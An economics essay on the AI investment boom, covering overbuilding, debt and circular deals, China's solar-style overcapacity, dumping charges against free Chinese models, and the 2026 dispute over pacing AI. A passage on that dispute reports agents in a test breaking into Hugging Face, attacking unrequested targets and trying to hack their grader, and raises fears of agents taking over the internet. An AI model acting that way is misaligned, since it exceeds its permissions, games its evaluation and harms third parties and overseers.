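Each company does better by building heavily, whatever its rival does. Both therefore build heavily and lose $10 billion each, although each could have made $30 billion if both had held back. Competition law would normally forbid them from agreeing to hold back.

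Executives are fairly open about the pressure to spend quickly. Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, told investors that it might be "more convenient" to spread the spending over 25 years, but that waiting would mean missing the opportunity. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company, Alphabet, said in November 2025 that the boom had "elements of irrationality" and that no company would be immune if it ended badly. Alphabet has kept increasing its spending since then.

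The trap depends on the −50, the loss from falling behind. If a company that built modestly while its rival built heavily lost only $5 billion, it would do better to hold back than to build heavily too and lose $10 billion. This might happen if the company could rent computing or license a rival's model. The argument that a country must accelerate also assumes that falling behind would be ruinous, which is doubtful if the country can rent or download a good model.

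Shareholders can also add to the damage from overspending by selling their shares. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 percent in October, their worst day ever, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled. Investors were also worried about slowing growth in search. Microsoft's shares rose about 4 percent after it reported faster cloud growth, so investors have not turned against AI spending in general.

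### The case that the boom must fail

In *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI* (2025), Servaas Storm, an economist at Delft University of Technology, argues that the investment cannot pay off, for four reasons. He expects users to pay too little for AI while the cost of running it keeps rising. He thinks companies will have to borrow enormous sums against chips that will be obsolete in two or three years. He also expects shortages of workers, transformers and grid connections to delay data centres. Finally, he argues that adding more chips and data cannot make language models reliable.

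The last prediction has been the least accurate. Models kept improving through 2026. You and Bye attribute the jump in revenue to coding agents becoming good enough to do substantial work around the end of 2025. Storm thought AI built for particular fields, including code generation, was useful but would not need such massive investment. However, general-purpose models now earn much of their revenue from coding.

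His argument about revenue is partly right. Competition is cutting prices, as he expected. Kress said that the price of a token, the small unit of text by which companies bill for AI, had fallen by nearly 60 percent since May. Customers would have to use 2.5 times as many tokens to keep revenue the same after such a fall. But weekly use on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many models, had grown 3.5-fold in three months, according to Kress. OpenRouter handles a small part of the market, but Anthropic's accounts show the same pattern. Price cuts and discounts cost it about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters, but its total revenue still rose by more than $5 billion.

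Anthropic is also the best evidence that AI can cover its costs. It had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, but a 15 percent profit margin excluding shares given to employees and a charitable donation programme. It still buys computing from others, some of it at high short-term prices, so its customers were paying nearly enough to cover expensive chips as well as staff and research. But the shares are a cost to the owners, and Anthropic's margin was shrinking.

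OpenAI looks more like the company Storm had in mind. On a similar adjusted basis, it lost $1.09 for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, reports that OpenAI's revenue run rate hardly changed between September and November and was about 20 percent below the company's target. This was partly because its new model was weak, and some customers may have moved to Anthropic or Google. Such a shift would be bad for OpenAI's investors but would not show that people want less AI.

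Storm was right about construction delays. Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. But his first and third reasons partly offset each other, since a slow build-out makes a glut less likely. In October, Microsoft's finance chief Amy Hood said that demand still exceeded supply. Delays help owners of working chips, although they hurt developers whose loans fall due before their buildings open.

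Greater efficiency could end the shortage faster than construction does. Meta expects to cut the cost of running its Muse agent by more than 90% within a year. If every company did the same and people gave AI only five times as much work, half of today's computers would be idle. So far, though, cheaper AI has increased use so much that demand for chips has risen.

### Borrowed and circular money

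Storm's warning about debt has held up better. In 2026, for the first time, the five largest builders will spend more on long-lived assets than they generate in cash from their operations, according to Van Nieuwerburgh. Fitzgerald calculates that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta had $62 billion left after investment over the past year, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

Companies also shift some of the cost to outside investors and lenders. Meta is putting up 20 percent of the expected $41 billion for data centres in Louisiana and Texas, which it will rent from 2028 and 2029, and outsiders are providing the other $33 billion or so. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that such arrangements hide some of the obligations and leave investors dependent on a few tenants. They also increase the damage if data centres lose value. If lenders have financed $80 of a $100 data centre and its value drops to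 $70, the owner loses its entire $20 stake and the lenders are $10 short.

Critics worry most about circular financing, in which a supplier funds its own customers. In September 2025, Nvidia committed to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI committed to buy millions of Nvidia's chips. OpenAI's finance chief said most of the money would go back to Nvidia. If a supplier invests $10 billion in a customer that spends it all on the supplier's chips, the supplier reports $10 billion of sales before anyone has paid to use AI.

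Suppliers in other industries also finance their customers. Boeing helps airlines finance its aircraft, and the arrangement works if passengers eventually buy enough tickets. Goswami cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that circular deals could account for up to 15 percent of Nvidia's revenue by 2027, so most of its revenue would still come from outside these deals.

Nvidia will guarantee up to $105 billion of OpenAI's rent for a planned campus in Ohio, building by building as each is completed. If OpenAI could not pay, Nvidia would owe the rent just as one of its largest customers stopped buying. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, puts Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion.

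The model companies have promised even more. OpenAI has committed to about $750 billion of computing by the end of 2029, or roughly $240 billion a year, nearly five times its current run rate. It has $130 billion on its balance sheet and expects to use up $45 billion in 2026, so it could survive a bad year but could not meet those commitments without much higher revenue or a lot of new investment. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Its finances are better than OpenAI's, but its commitments equal 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

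### What railways and fibre left behind

Goswami calls the boom a "productive bubble" because he expects the infrastructure to outlast the companies that paid for it. Britain's railway mania of the 1840s is an early example and took a similar share of the national economy. Railway shares lost more than half their value between 1845 and 1850, and many middle-class families lost their savings. But the network roughly tripled between 1843 and 1850, to about 6,000 miles, and trains still run on much of it.

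American telecoms companies repeated the experience in the 1990s. They laid about 80 million miles of optical fibre, and at the peak between 85 and 95 percent of it carried no traffic. WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq share index fell 78 percent between March 2000 and October 2002. Demand took about ten years to catch up with the fibre. Meanwhile, bandwidth became so cheap that other companies could build online video and cloud computing on it.

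AI chips would not keep their value through a wait that long. If demand for a new $41 billion campus arrived ten years late, its computers, which made up two thirds of the original cost, would be too old to compete and well past the six years over which Google depreciates them. The buildings and power supply would have half of their 20-year life left and be worth about $7 billion. A buyer could use the power connections and data halls but would have to fill the halls with new equipment. Fibre owners, by contrast, could often increase capacity by replacing only the equipment at the ends of the cable.

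Much less capacity is also idle now than in 2000. In Northern Virginia, the largest American market, less than 1 percent of rentable data-centre space was empty in 2024, and the latest chips are still scarce. But Goswami adds that many companies use their own AI chips less than half the time, and that builders are sizing new sites for AI-agent workloads that have yet to arrive. A company may therefore rent every available chip today and return many when its contracts end.

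### Gains for investors and for the country

Investors can lose money on a build-out that benefits the country. Suppose companies spend $1 trillion and earn back $600 billion in today's money, while users gain $700 billion more than they pay. Investors lose $400 billion, but the country is $300 billion better off if all the users live there. It gains less if some of them live abroad. The country also gives up whatever else it could have built with the same workers, power and money. Storm would have preferred factories, roads and a better electricity grid.

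The construction boom is a poor measure of this benefit. The Council of Economic Advisers' 1.3 percent for early 2025, like Goswami's figure of about 1.1 percent, includes data centres whether or not anyone uses them. Imported chips reduce the boost to GDP, because statisticians subtract imports when calculating it.

Investment adds to growth only while it is rising. In a $32 trillion economy, an increase in AI investment from $400 billion to $800 billion adds about 1.25 percentage points to that year's growth, before subtracting imports. If investment stays at $800 billion the next year, it adds nothing to growth, and if it falls back to $400 billion, it subtracts about 1.25 points. A lasting rise in productivity, by contrast, keeps output higher even after construction ends. For example, a hospital that has become able to treat more patients with the same staff can continue to do so.

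### What a crash would do to America's lead

A crash would therefore slow the economy by reducing construction and by lowering share prices, which would shrink Americans' retirement savings, much of which are held in technology companies. The seven largest made up almost 37 percent of the S&P 500's value in October 2025, according to Storm. On 4 December 2026, after news of OpenAI's flat revenue, Nvidia's shares fell 8 percent and those of CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, fell 12 percent. A difficult Senate hearing for Huang the day before had also unsettled Nvidia's investors.

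The harm from a crash in the AI build-out would depend a good deal on who had financed it. Shareholders bore most of the losses in 2000, and American output fell by less than 1 percent in the recession that followed. In 2008, banks and other lenders took heavy losses on housing and stopped lending even to sound businesses, and output fell by about 4 percent. The growing use of debt makes the AI boom more dangerous than it was when the largest companies paid for nearly everything out of profits.

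Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) argues that a crash could also help China. American AI companies, short of money, might raise prices, lay off skilled staff and turn to military contracts. Chinese companies, with cheaper open models and both state and private funding, could then win customers across the developing world. Once a country has built Chinese models into its public services, switching back would be expensive.

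The London institute's claim that language models had reached a plateau, one of its reasons for expecting a crash, is out of date. The rest of its argument doesn't depend on that claim, because a boom can collapse while its technology improves, as the internet boom did in 2000. But the aftermath of that crash is a reason to doubt that the United States would lose its position after an AI crash. Amazon's shares fell by more than 90 percent, yet American companies went on to dominate the internet in most of the world. After an AI crash, Google or Microsoft could buy data centres from bankrupt owners, and cheap computing could help new companies compete with Chinese ones on price.

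The lead at the frontier would be harder to protect because it depends on constant spending. You and Bye describe a loop in which better models earn more revenue, which pays for the computing needed to train still better models. A crash could reverse this loop. If American laboratories could not finance larger training runs for two years while Chinese ones carried on, a lead of some months could disappear. A government that tried to protect the lead by pushing companies to build faster than demand justified would make such a crash more likely.

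## China's AI overbuilding and the charge of dumping

Chinese AI companies might gain from an American crash, but China has an overbuilding problem too. Beijing names the industries it wants to grow, and local governments and state-owned banks help pay for them. A government that wants an industry for its own sake can tolerate losses that would drive investors away, so building can continue long after it stops being profitable. Foreign producers then have to compete with the surplus.

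### "Those who fall behind get beaten"

Chinese students learn in compulsory history lessons that the Qing, the last imperial dynasty, closed the country to the outside world, missed the Industrial Revolution and suffered humiliating defeats by Europeans and the Japanese. The magazine Asterisk traces the usual moral, "those who fall behind get beaten", to a line of Stalin's from 1931 that Mao adapted in 1956. According to openDemocracy's *Understanding China’s pragmatic AI optimism*, many Chinese people apply the same lesson to AI and feel that the country can't afford to slow down. The keenest believers include the Industrial Party, an online community that puts industrial strength above everything else. Its best-known work is *The Morning Star of Lingao*, a long internet novel in which several hundred modern Chinese travel back to 1628 to start an industrial revolution.

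Government advisers also make an economic argument for AI. Property prices have collapsed, consumers spend little, and the working-age population has been shrinking since 2015. *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025) describes accelerationist advisers who call AI a "new productive force" that will pull every other industry along. Ji Mo, an economist at DBS Bank, expects AI to offset part of the cost of ageing. The Carnegie Endowment notes that the legal scholar Zhang Linghan took the title of her analysis of the 2023 generative AI rules from a phrase common in party circles, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security". Regulators had softened those rules after scholars and companies complained that the draft was impossible to obey.

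The Qing example fits Jeffrey Ding's argument about adoption better than it fits the case for a race to build the most advanced model. When China went to war with Japan in 1894, its northern fleet had two German-built battleships bigger than anything in the Japanese navy. But it lost, partly because it was short of good shells and the southern fleets stayed out of the fight. The Qing had bought some of the best machines in the world but could not organise their use.

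The claim about ageing is more plausible. If the workforce shrinks by 0.8 percent a year and labour earns half of national income, output grows about 0.4 percentage points more slowly. Goldman Sachs expects AI to add that much to American growth by 2034, so a similar gain in China would offset the loss. But youth unemployment in China is close to 17 percent. For now the country is short of jobs and customers, and using AI to produce more with fewer workers does not directly create either.

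### How a national target becomes a glut

The State Council, China's cabinet, announced in 2017 that it wanted the country to be a global leader in AI by 2030. Local officials learn from such plans what Beijing values, but the plans usually don't specify which province should build what. Officials win promotion partly by attracting investment, and a factory pays much of its tax where it produces, wherever its customers are, so each province has good reason to want its own factories. If ten provinces each build enough to supply 15 percent of the national market, together they can supply 150 percent of it.

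Cheap money makes these projects look profitable. Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026), in *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, explain that capital controls stop Chinese households from moving their savings abroad, so the money stays in state-owned banks that can lend it cheaply. For example, a factory that costs 100 million yuan and lasts ten years must earn 16.3 million yuan a year after running costs to give a private investor a 10 percent return. If a bank loan at 3 percent funds it instead, it needs to earn only 11.7 million a year to repay the lender. If the province also pays 30 percent of the construction cost, the factory needs only 8.2 million, about half of what the private investor would need.

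When too many factories open, prices fall. In most countries, the weakest companies would eventually go bankrupt and their factories would close. A Chinese local government may instead rescue its own company, because a closure would eliminate jobs, reduce tax revenue and leave local banks with unpaid loans. Each province would benefit if the others closed their factories first. When the home market is full, companies export what they can, and foreign governments complain about dumping.

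### Solar panels

The solar industry went through all these stages more than once. Suntech, a Wuxi company that had been the world's largest panel maker, defaulted on its bonds in 2013 after a first glut. A second, much larger glut followed a rush of investment in the early 2020s. By the end of 2024, Chinese factories could make roughly 1,000 gigawatts of panels a year, while the world installed about 600.

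The price of solar panels in China fell from about 1.8 yuan per watt at the start of 2023 to about 0.7 yuan at the end of 2024. In October 2024, the industry association calculated that even good producers needed at least 0.68 yuan per watt to cover their costs, but some companies still bid less. Longi, one of the largest manufacturers, earned 10.8 billion yuan in 2023 and lost 8.6 billion in 2024. Longi and four of its main competitors cut about 87,000 jobs in 2024, nearly a third of their workforce.

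Part of the manufacturers' losses went to foreign buyers through low prices. China exported about 240 gigawatts of solar panels in 2024. If each watt sold for 0.1 yuan less than its full cost, Chinese investors, lenders and taxpayers in effect gave the rest of the world 24 billion yuan, or more than $3 billion.

China's spending on solar also gave it over 80 percent of the world's capacity at every stage of panel manufacturing, and cheap panels generate a growing share of its electricity. An accelerationist could call that a success, and it may be one for the country as a whole. But many of the companies that built this capacity lost a lot of money, and nobody has shown that the benefits were worth more than the subsidies, the bad loans and whatever else the money could have built.

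### How far AI has followed solar

The early stages look much the same in AI. Provinces drew up their own strategies after 2017, built research parks and offered subsidies to attract companies. China's share of the world's equity investment in AI start-ups jumped from 11 percent in 2016 to 48 percent in 2017. The party secretary of Guangxi, a poor southern region with little AI industry, declared that it "cannot be absent" from the field. Some provinces offer vouchers that cover 20 to 50 percent of the cloud computing cost of training a model.

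Duplication and a price war followed. By early 2026, developers had registered 820 large language models with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, had complained in 2023 that repeatedly developing the same basic model was a tremendous waste. Alibaba cut the price of one of its models by 97 percent in May 2024. Many smaller developers have since given up. The Daily Economy's *China’s AI Hype Echoes Mao’s ‘Satellite’ Era* compares the remaining companies to the shoe manufacturers who moved into solar panels when subsidies became available. Its count of more than 4,300 AI companies, however, includes many that don't develop models.

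Surplus models waste far less money than surplus factories. If each of the 820 models had cost $10 million to develop, and most probably cost much less, the total would be about $8 billion. In *Examining China's AI Financing*, Rhodium Group expects the 13 Chinese companies it surveyed to spend $139 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, twice as much as in 2025. A serious glut would therefore have to be in data centres.

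The comparison with solar is weaker here. China's AI spending is still only 15 to 20 percent of America's. It equals about 0.6 percent of China's economy, compared with 2.5 percent in the United States. China also can't make or buy as many advanced chips as it wants, a limit it didn't face in making solar panels. Tencent's investment fell in 2025 because it had trouble getting enough chips.

Kotasthane and colleagues dispute that computing is scarce, citing reports of idle capacity at Chinese cloud providers. But scarcity and idle capacity can coexist. In 2023 and 2024, local governments built many data centres in western provinces with cheap power, often far from customers and with chips that suited few of them. By early 2025, Chinese media were reporting that much of this new capacity stood unused. A company that needs thousands of the latest chips in Shanghai isn't helped by idle older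 ones in Gansu. Kotasthane and colleagues also mention that cloud providers have been under pressure to raise their prices, which doesn't happen in a general glut. China seems to have wasted money on unsuitable data centres and still not have enough of the kind its companies need.

The financing of Chinese AI also looks more like that of American AI than the solar precedent would suggest. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together had 170 billion yuan of cash left after investment in 2025, but were short by 16 billion yuan in the first half of 2026. Chinese AI companies cover such gaps mainly by selling shares and borrowing from banks. The model developer DeepSeek is raising at least $12 billion in a round backed by Tencent, according to *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026). Private shareholders would lose a good deal of money in a Chinese AI crash, and Rhodium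 Group thinks further expansion probably depends on the stock market. Rhodium expects the state to invest mostly in chips rather than in the leading model developers.

### Doubts inside China

Several Chinese experts worried early on that China would overbuild AI as it had solar. Pan Helin, an economist who advises the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, warned in 2025 that local governments were blindly supporting new industries and risked creating significant overcapacity. Tan Tieniu, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said that provinces and cities didn't all need to duplicate each other's efforts, and that the result could be "a tangle of bad debts". In July 2025, Xi Jinping asked officials whether every province really had to develop AI, computing power and electric cars.

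The three wanted fewer and better projects, but none was asking China to slow AI down. The central government has since told regions to avoid disorderly competition and to build on their own strengths. It is doubtful that the government can enforce this, because a governor who holds back while others build may lose the investment. Fu also thinks that Xi may press ahead anyway if rivalry with Washington intensifies.

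Other critics doubt the promised growth. Wu Xiaoying, an economist at Peking University, says heavy investment in AI has not yet raised productivity across the Chinese economy. The Tencent Research Institute, whose parent company sells AI, has argued that much of the growth linked to AI has come from the investment itself. Both criticisms closely match the American figures.

In *Why China can’t win the AI-led industrial revolution* (2026), the Stanford economists Di Guo and Chenggang Xu argue that an industrial revolution needs customers as well as inventions. High American wages give companies a reason to automate, and rich households and firms pay for each new product, which finances the next one. China, in their view, is stuck with weak demand, overcapacity, unemployment and falling prices. Its leading models have attracted far fewer users than ChatGPT, and those users are mostly in China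 and often pay nothing. Guo and Xu compare China's government-financed push for AI and chips to the Soviet Union's spending on the arms race.

The argument is strongest where it connects to how China finances industry. A family that earns 1 percent interest instead of 3 on 100,000 yuan of savings has 2,000 yuan less to spend each year. Across hundreds of millions of families, this leaves companies with cheap loans but too few customers. AI doesn't change that, and could make it worse if its profits go to companies while displaced workers cut their spending.

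But China took over the solar industry despite weak demand at home, because it could sell abroad. Its factories also install more than half of the world's new industrial robots, despite low wages. More than 600 million people in China now use generative AI, more than twice as many as a year earlier, although many of them pay little or nothing. The paper's claim that industrial revolutions have only ever started in advanced democracies also oversimplifies the history. Few British men and no women could vote for Parliament in 1780, and Germany led the world in chemicals under the Kaiser. Weak demand is a good reason to expect poor returns on Chinese AI, but a weaker reason to think China can't lead.

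### Whether free models count as dumping

American politicians and investors often describe China's open-weight models as the latest case of dumping. They can cite *China's AI Strategy*, a September 2025 essay by Di Dongsheng, a professor at Renmin University who is in frequent contact with Chinese officials. Di urges China to use subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to win developing countries over to Chinese AI, "even at a loss if necessary".

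Trade law, however, defines dumping by price rather than motive. The main test in the WTO's *Agreement on Implementation of Article VI*, which governs such cases, is whether the export price is below the price in the exporter's home market. A complaint must also include evidence that the imports harm a domestic industry, according to a summary by the U.S. Department of Commerce.

A recent case over active anode material, used in lithium-ion batteries, shows how the rule normally works. The US Commerce Department estimated what the Chinese material should have cost and compared that with the price importers paid. MLex (2025) reports preliminary dumping rates of 93.5 percent for dozens of companies and 102.72 percent for all other Chinese exporters. At the lower rate, a shipment sold for $1,000 should have cost $1,935. The department confirmed both dumping and subsidies in its *Final Affirmative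 Determinations in the Antidumping and Countervailing Duty Investigations* (2026).

An open-weight model doesn't fit this procedure. Its developer also charges Chinese users nothing, so the export price is no lower than the price at home. When a company also sells below cost at home, the treaty lets investigators compare the export price with the cost of production plus a reasonable profit. But the cost of one copy is close to arbitrary, because making another copy costs almost nothing and the training cost per copy depends on the number of downloads. Kotasthane and colleagues cite an estimate of about $200 million for training a leading open-weight model in 2026. That is $200 a copy if spread over a million downloads, or $2 if spread over a hundred million.

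A dumping charge also faces more basic obstacles. The treaty covers goods, the WTO's rules on services contain no equivalent, and governments have never settled whether a downloaded file is a good or a service. Even if they classed it as a good, a 100 percent duty on a free download would be zero. Harm to American companies would also be hard to prove while Anthropic's revenue is growing twelvefold in a year.

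The accusation of subsidy has more substance than the charge of dumping. Computing vouchers and state investment funds lower a developer's costs whatever price it charges, and trade law treats subsidies separately from dumping. But the usual remedy for both is a duty on goods at the border, which can't be collected on a free file.

Companies can also have ordinary commercial reasons for giving models away. Alibaba sells cloud computing, and developers who start with its free Qwen models often rent its servers to run them. Its cloud revenue grew by 34 percent in the year to September 2025. Meta, an American company, gave away its Llama models without Chinese state support. Yang Zhilin, the founder of the Chinese developer Moonshot, said in 2024 that giving models away made sense mainly for companies that were behind, and Moonshot began giving away its own models in 2025.

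Chinese models may also be cheap to make. Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI, says Chinese companies spend less than a tenth as much on training as the top American ones and get 90 to 95 percent of the capability. Some of the saving comes from efficient design, and some from distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. American agencies accuse six leading Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale, often through fake accounts. If the agencies are right, American laboratories have paid for part of the research behind their cheapest competitors. That would be a serious grievance, but it is closer to theft than to dumping, and anti-dumping duties would not address it.

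### American companies that use Chinese models

On 20 November 2026, two Republican committee chairmen published the results of a seven-month investigation into how American companies use Chinese AI models. The report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China compares the models to Huawei and ZTE equipment, which small American telecoms companies bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to set up a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment. The chairmen say that leading Chinese developers can bear heavy losses because state funds and subsidised computing support them, and they expect Beijing to use cheap models to create lasting dependence.

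In its press release *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the House Select Committee on China accuses China of trying to get American companies "addicted". Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, used the same word in 2025 about selling American chips to Chinese developers. Both governments evidently think that a supplier gains power over its customers, and each dislikes depending on the other's suppliers.

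Chinese models made up 41 percent of the past year's downloads from the leading library of open models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The best American open-weight model ranked tenth, behind six Chinese ones, in the latest comparison the House committees had seen. Chinese models are also popular abroad. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the four most-used models on OpenRouter in one week all came from Chinese companies.

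IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes how the three companies in the investigation use Chinese AI models. Airbnb runs adapted versions of Qwen on servers in the United States, where they handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and summarise 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash, a food delivery company, has used 25 families of Chinese models. Anysphere built the main model in its coding tool, Cursor, on a model from Moonshot. The public learned this only when an outside developer recognised the Moonshot model. Airbnb and DoorDash said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing.

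The buyers clearly gain. Suppose an American company pays an American laboratory $10 million a year for a model that costs the laboratory $5 million to run. The company switches to a free Chinese model that does the job equally well, and pays an American data centre $2 million to run it, which costs the data centre $1.5 million.

| | Gain or loss, $m a year |
|---|---|
| Company that uses AI | +8.0 |
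| American laboratory | −5.0 |
| American data centre | +0.5 |
| Chinese developer | 0 |
| United States as a whole | +3.5 |

Companies that stay with American models also benefit. In 2026, OpenAI announced price cuts of 80 and 20 percent on two of its models, and Anthropic dropped a planned increase. *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026) attributes this to Chinese competition. In a July letter, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (House Select Committee on China, 2026), the chairmen admitted that Chinese models can offer competitive performance at lower cost. Chinese experts told the Global Times, a state newspaper, that curbs would raise costs for American companies and consumers. The source has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but these prices support it.

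The $5 million the laboratory lost would also have helped to pay for research. A company that spends $10 billion a year on research and keeps 40 cents of each dollar of sales after running costs needs annual sales of $25 billion to cover it. If competition cuts the 40 cents to 20, the company needs $50 billion. Today's low prices may therefore slow later progress, unless somebody else finances the research.

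### Whether losses can buy an industry

Selling at a loss makes commercial sense if the seller can raise prices once its competitors are gone. The chairmen think this stage has begun. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its best models. Kotasthane and colleagues expect gradual restrictions from about late 2028, once a few large Chinese companies dominate the market and enough foreign customers depend on them.

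A supplier of free models has little hold over its customers, though, because they keep the copies they have downloaded. In *Flooding the AI Frontier*, bturtel, who runs an AI start-up, sees the resemblance to subsidised manufacturing but points out that replacing one model with another can be as simple as changing one setting. The investigation mostly supports this. DoorDash said it could move most of its uses to other models almost immediately, while one built into a larger system might take six months. Even that would be far quicker and cheaper than replacing telecoms equipment across the country. Customers who also depend on Alibaba's cloud, or who need each new version, would find it harder to leave.

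American solar manufacturers had already lost much of their business when the United States imposed duties on Chinese cells in 2012, and few of those that closed reopened. Selling at a loss can therefore help a country take over an industry even if prices never rise again, because its competitors close factories and lose skilled workers. The chairmen's proposal for an American open-weight programme makes more sense as insurance against losing an industry this way than as a response to dumping. Their other main proposal, to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, is based on security risks that would remain even if the models were expensive.

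American AI companies are much better placed than those solar manufacturers were. Google and Meta can fund research from advertising, and customers still pay a premium for the best models. The price war also hurts Chinese developers, whose revenues are far below those of their American rivals. A free Chinese model reduces OpenAI's income without earning DeepSeek any. Chinese developers can therefore keep offering free models only as long as shareholders, richer parent companies or the state are willing to fund them.

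The solar pattern seems more likely to repeat itself with chips, in which the Chinese state has invested more than $150 billion since 2014. Chips are physical goods that provinces can compete to produce and companies can sell abroad below cost, and anti-dumping law plainly applies to them. Dumping of AI chips is still some way off, because Chinese factories can't yet make enough good ones for customers at home.

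## Whether to slow down alone, together or not at all

The risk of overbuilding is a reason to invest more carefully, but accelerationists can answer that a country can't choose its own speed while its rivals keep going. In September 2026, the heads of several American AI companies said they wanted to slow down together, and President Trump rejected the idea because of China.

### The dispute of September 2026

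Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned as a researcher at Anthropic, told the BBC that at the current rate of progress there was "a strong chance that we could all die in the immediate future", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. On 12 September his former boss proposed a slowdown.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for pacing AI development. First, progress had sped up sharply since about the summer because AI was doing more of the work of building the next AI. Second, during a test, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the system that graded them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

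Amodei's plan had three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with help from governments because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones and find ways to verify it. Training would continue throughout. Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because researchers could learn little about dangerous AI from the weak models of the time. He wrote that an extra year or two with current models could greatly reduce the risk.

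Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, names Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Elon Musk as rivals who supported him. Seven months earlier, Musk had said that only AI and robots could save the United States from bankruptcy. Musk's two positions are consistent only if he thinks the country can wait a little longer for AI without going bankrupt.

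Trump replied the next day that the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins", as AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports. On 14 September, in a phone call with Nvidia's Jensen Huang, he called the warnings a hoax. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, wanted some guardrails but feared losing the lead over China. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, wanted to slow down, but neither man said what Congress should do.

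Beijing was hostile too. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would only disrupt efforts to govern AI. He had some reason to be offended. Amodei had written that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world, and Anthropic had already argued that democracies must stay ahead and should not help the Chinese Communist Party catch up. A plan that asks China to slow down and remain second offers it very little. But Chinese leaders have their own worries about AI. Hyams (2026), in *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*, notes that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, argued that month that AI threatened the party's rule and needed more control.

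Other critics suspected the companies' motives. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning that he wanted rules that would hold back newer competitors. Sacks added that a company frightened by its own models could slow down without anyone's permission. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the competition and preparing to sell shares. He objected to letting the industry police itself. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, thought the proposal might be sincere but would also help the leading laboratories by giving them time to deal with the effects of their own models' progress. These objections are a good reason for someone outside the industry to set the pace, but they have no bearing on whether the danger is real.

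### What governments and companies did next

Xi Jinping visited the White House later that month, and the two governments took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. American companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. By 3 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), six of them had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Washington accepted something close to the outside scrutiny that Amodei proposed as a first step, without any limit on the speed of AI development.

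On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asked for a law requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing in general. He still called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic also adopted its own speed limit. It will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one, and it delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic was therefore willing to wait alone for only about a fifth as long as it would accept if its rivals had to wait too.

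Lifland thinks this is far too little. He expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and the American lead over China is much shorter than that. He would pause research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing.

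### A game between two countries

A simple game shows why people who all dislike the race may still join it. The United States and China each choose to slow down or speed up. The numbers are invented and show how good each outcome is for each country, with the American payoff first.

| | China paces | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| United States paces | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| United States accelerates | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

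Accelerating gives the United States a payoff of 5 instead of 3 if China paces its AI development, and 2 instead of 1 if China accelerates. China faces the same choice, so both accelerate and get 2 each, although they could have had 3 each if both had paced. Rival AI companies overbuild for the same reason. A treaty would not help unless it came with penalties, because each side would gain by breaking it.

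These payoffs leave out accidents that harm both countries. An AI that escaped control and spread through the internet would reach beyond the country that built it. The next table subtracts 3 from each country's payoff whenever either one accelerates.

| | China paces | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| United States paces | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| United States accelerates | 2, −2 | −1, −1 |

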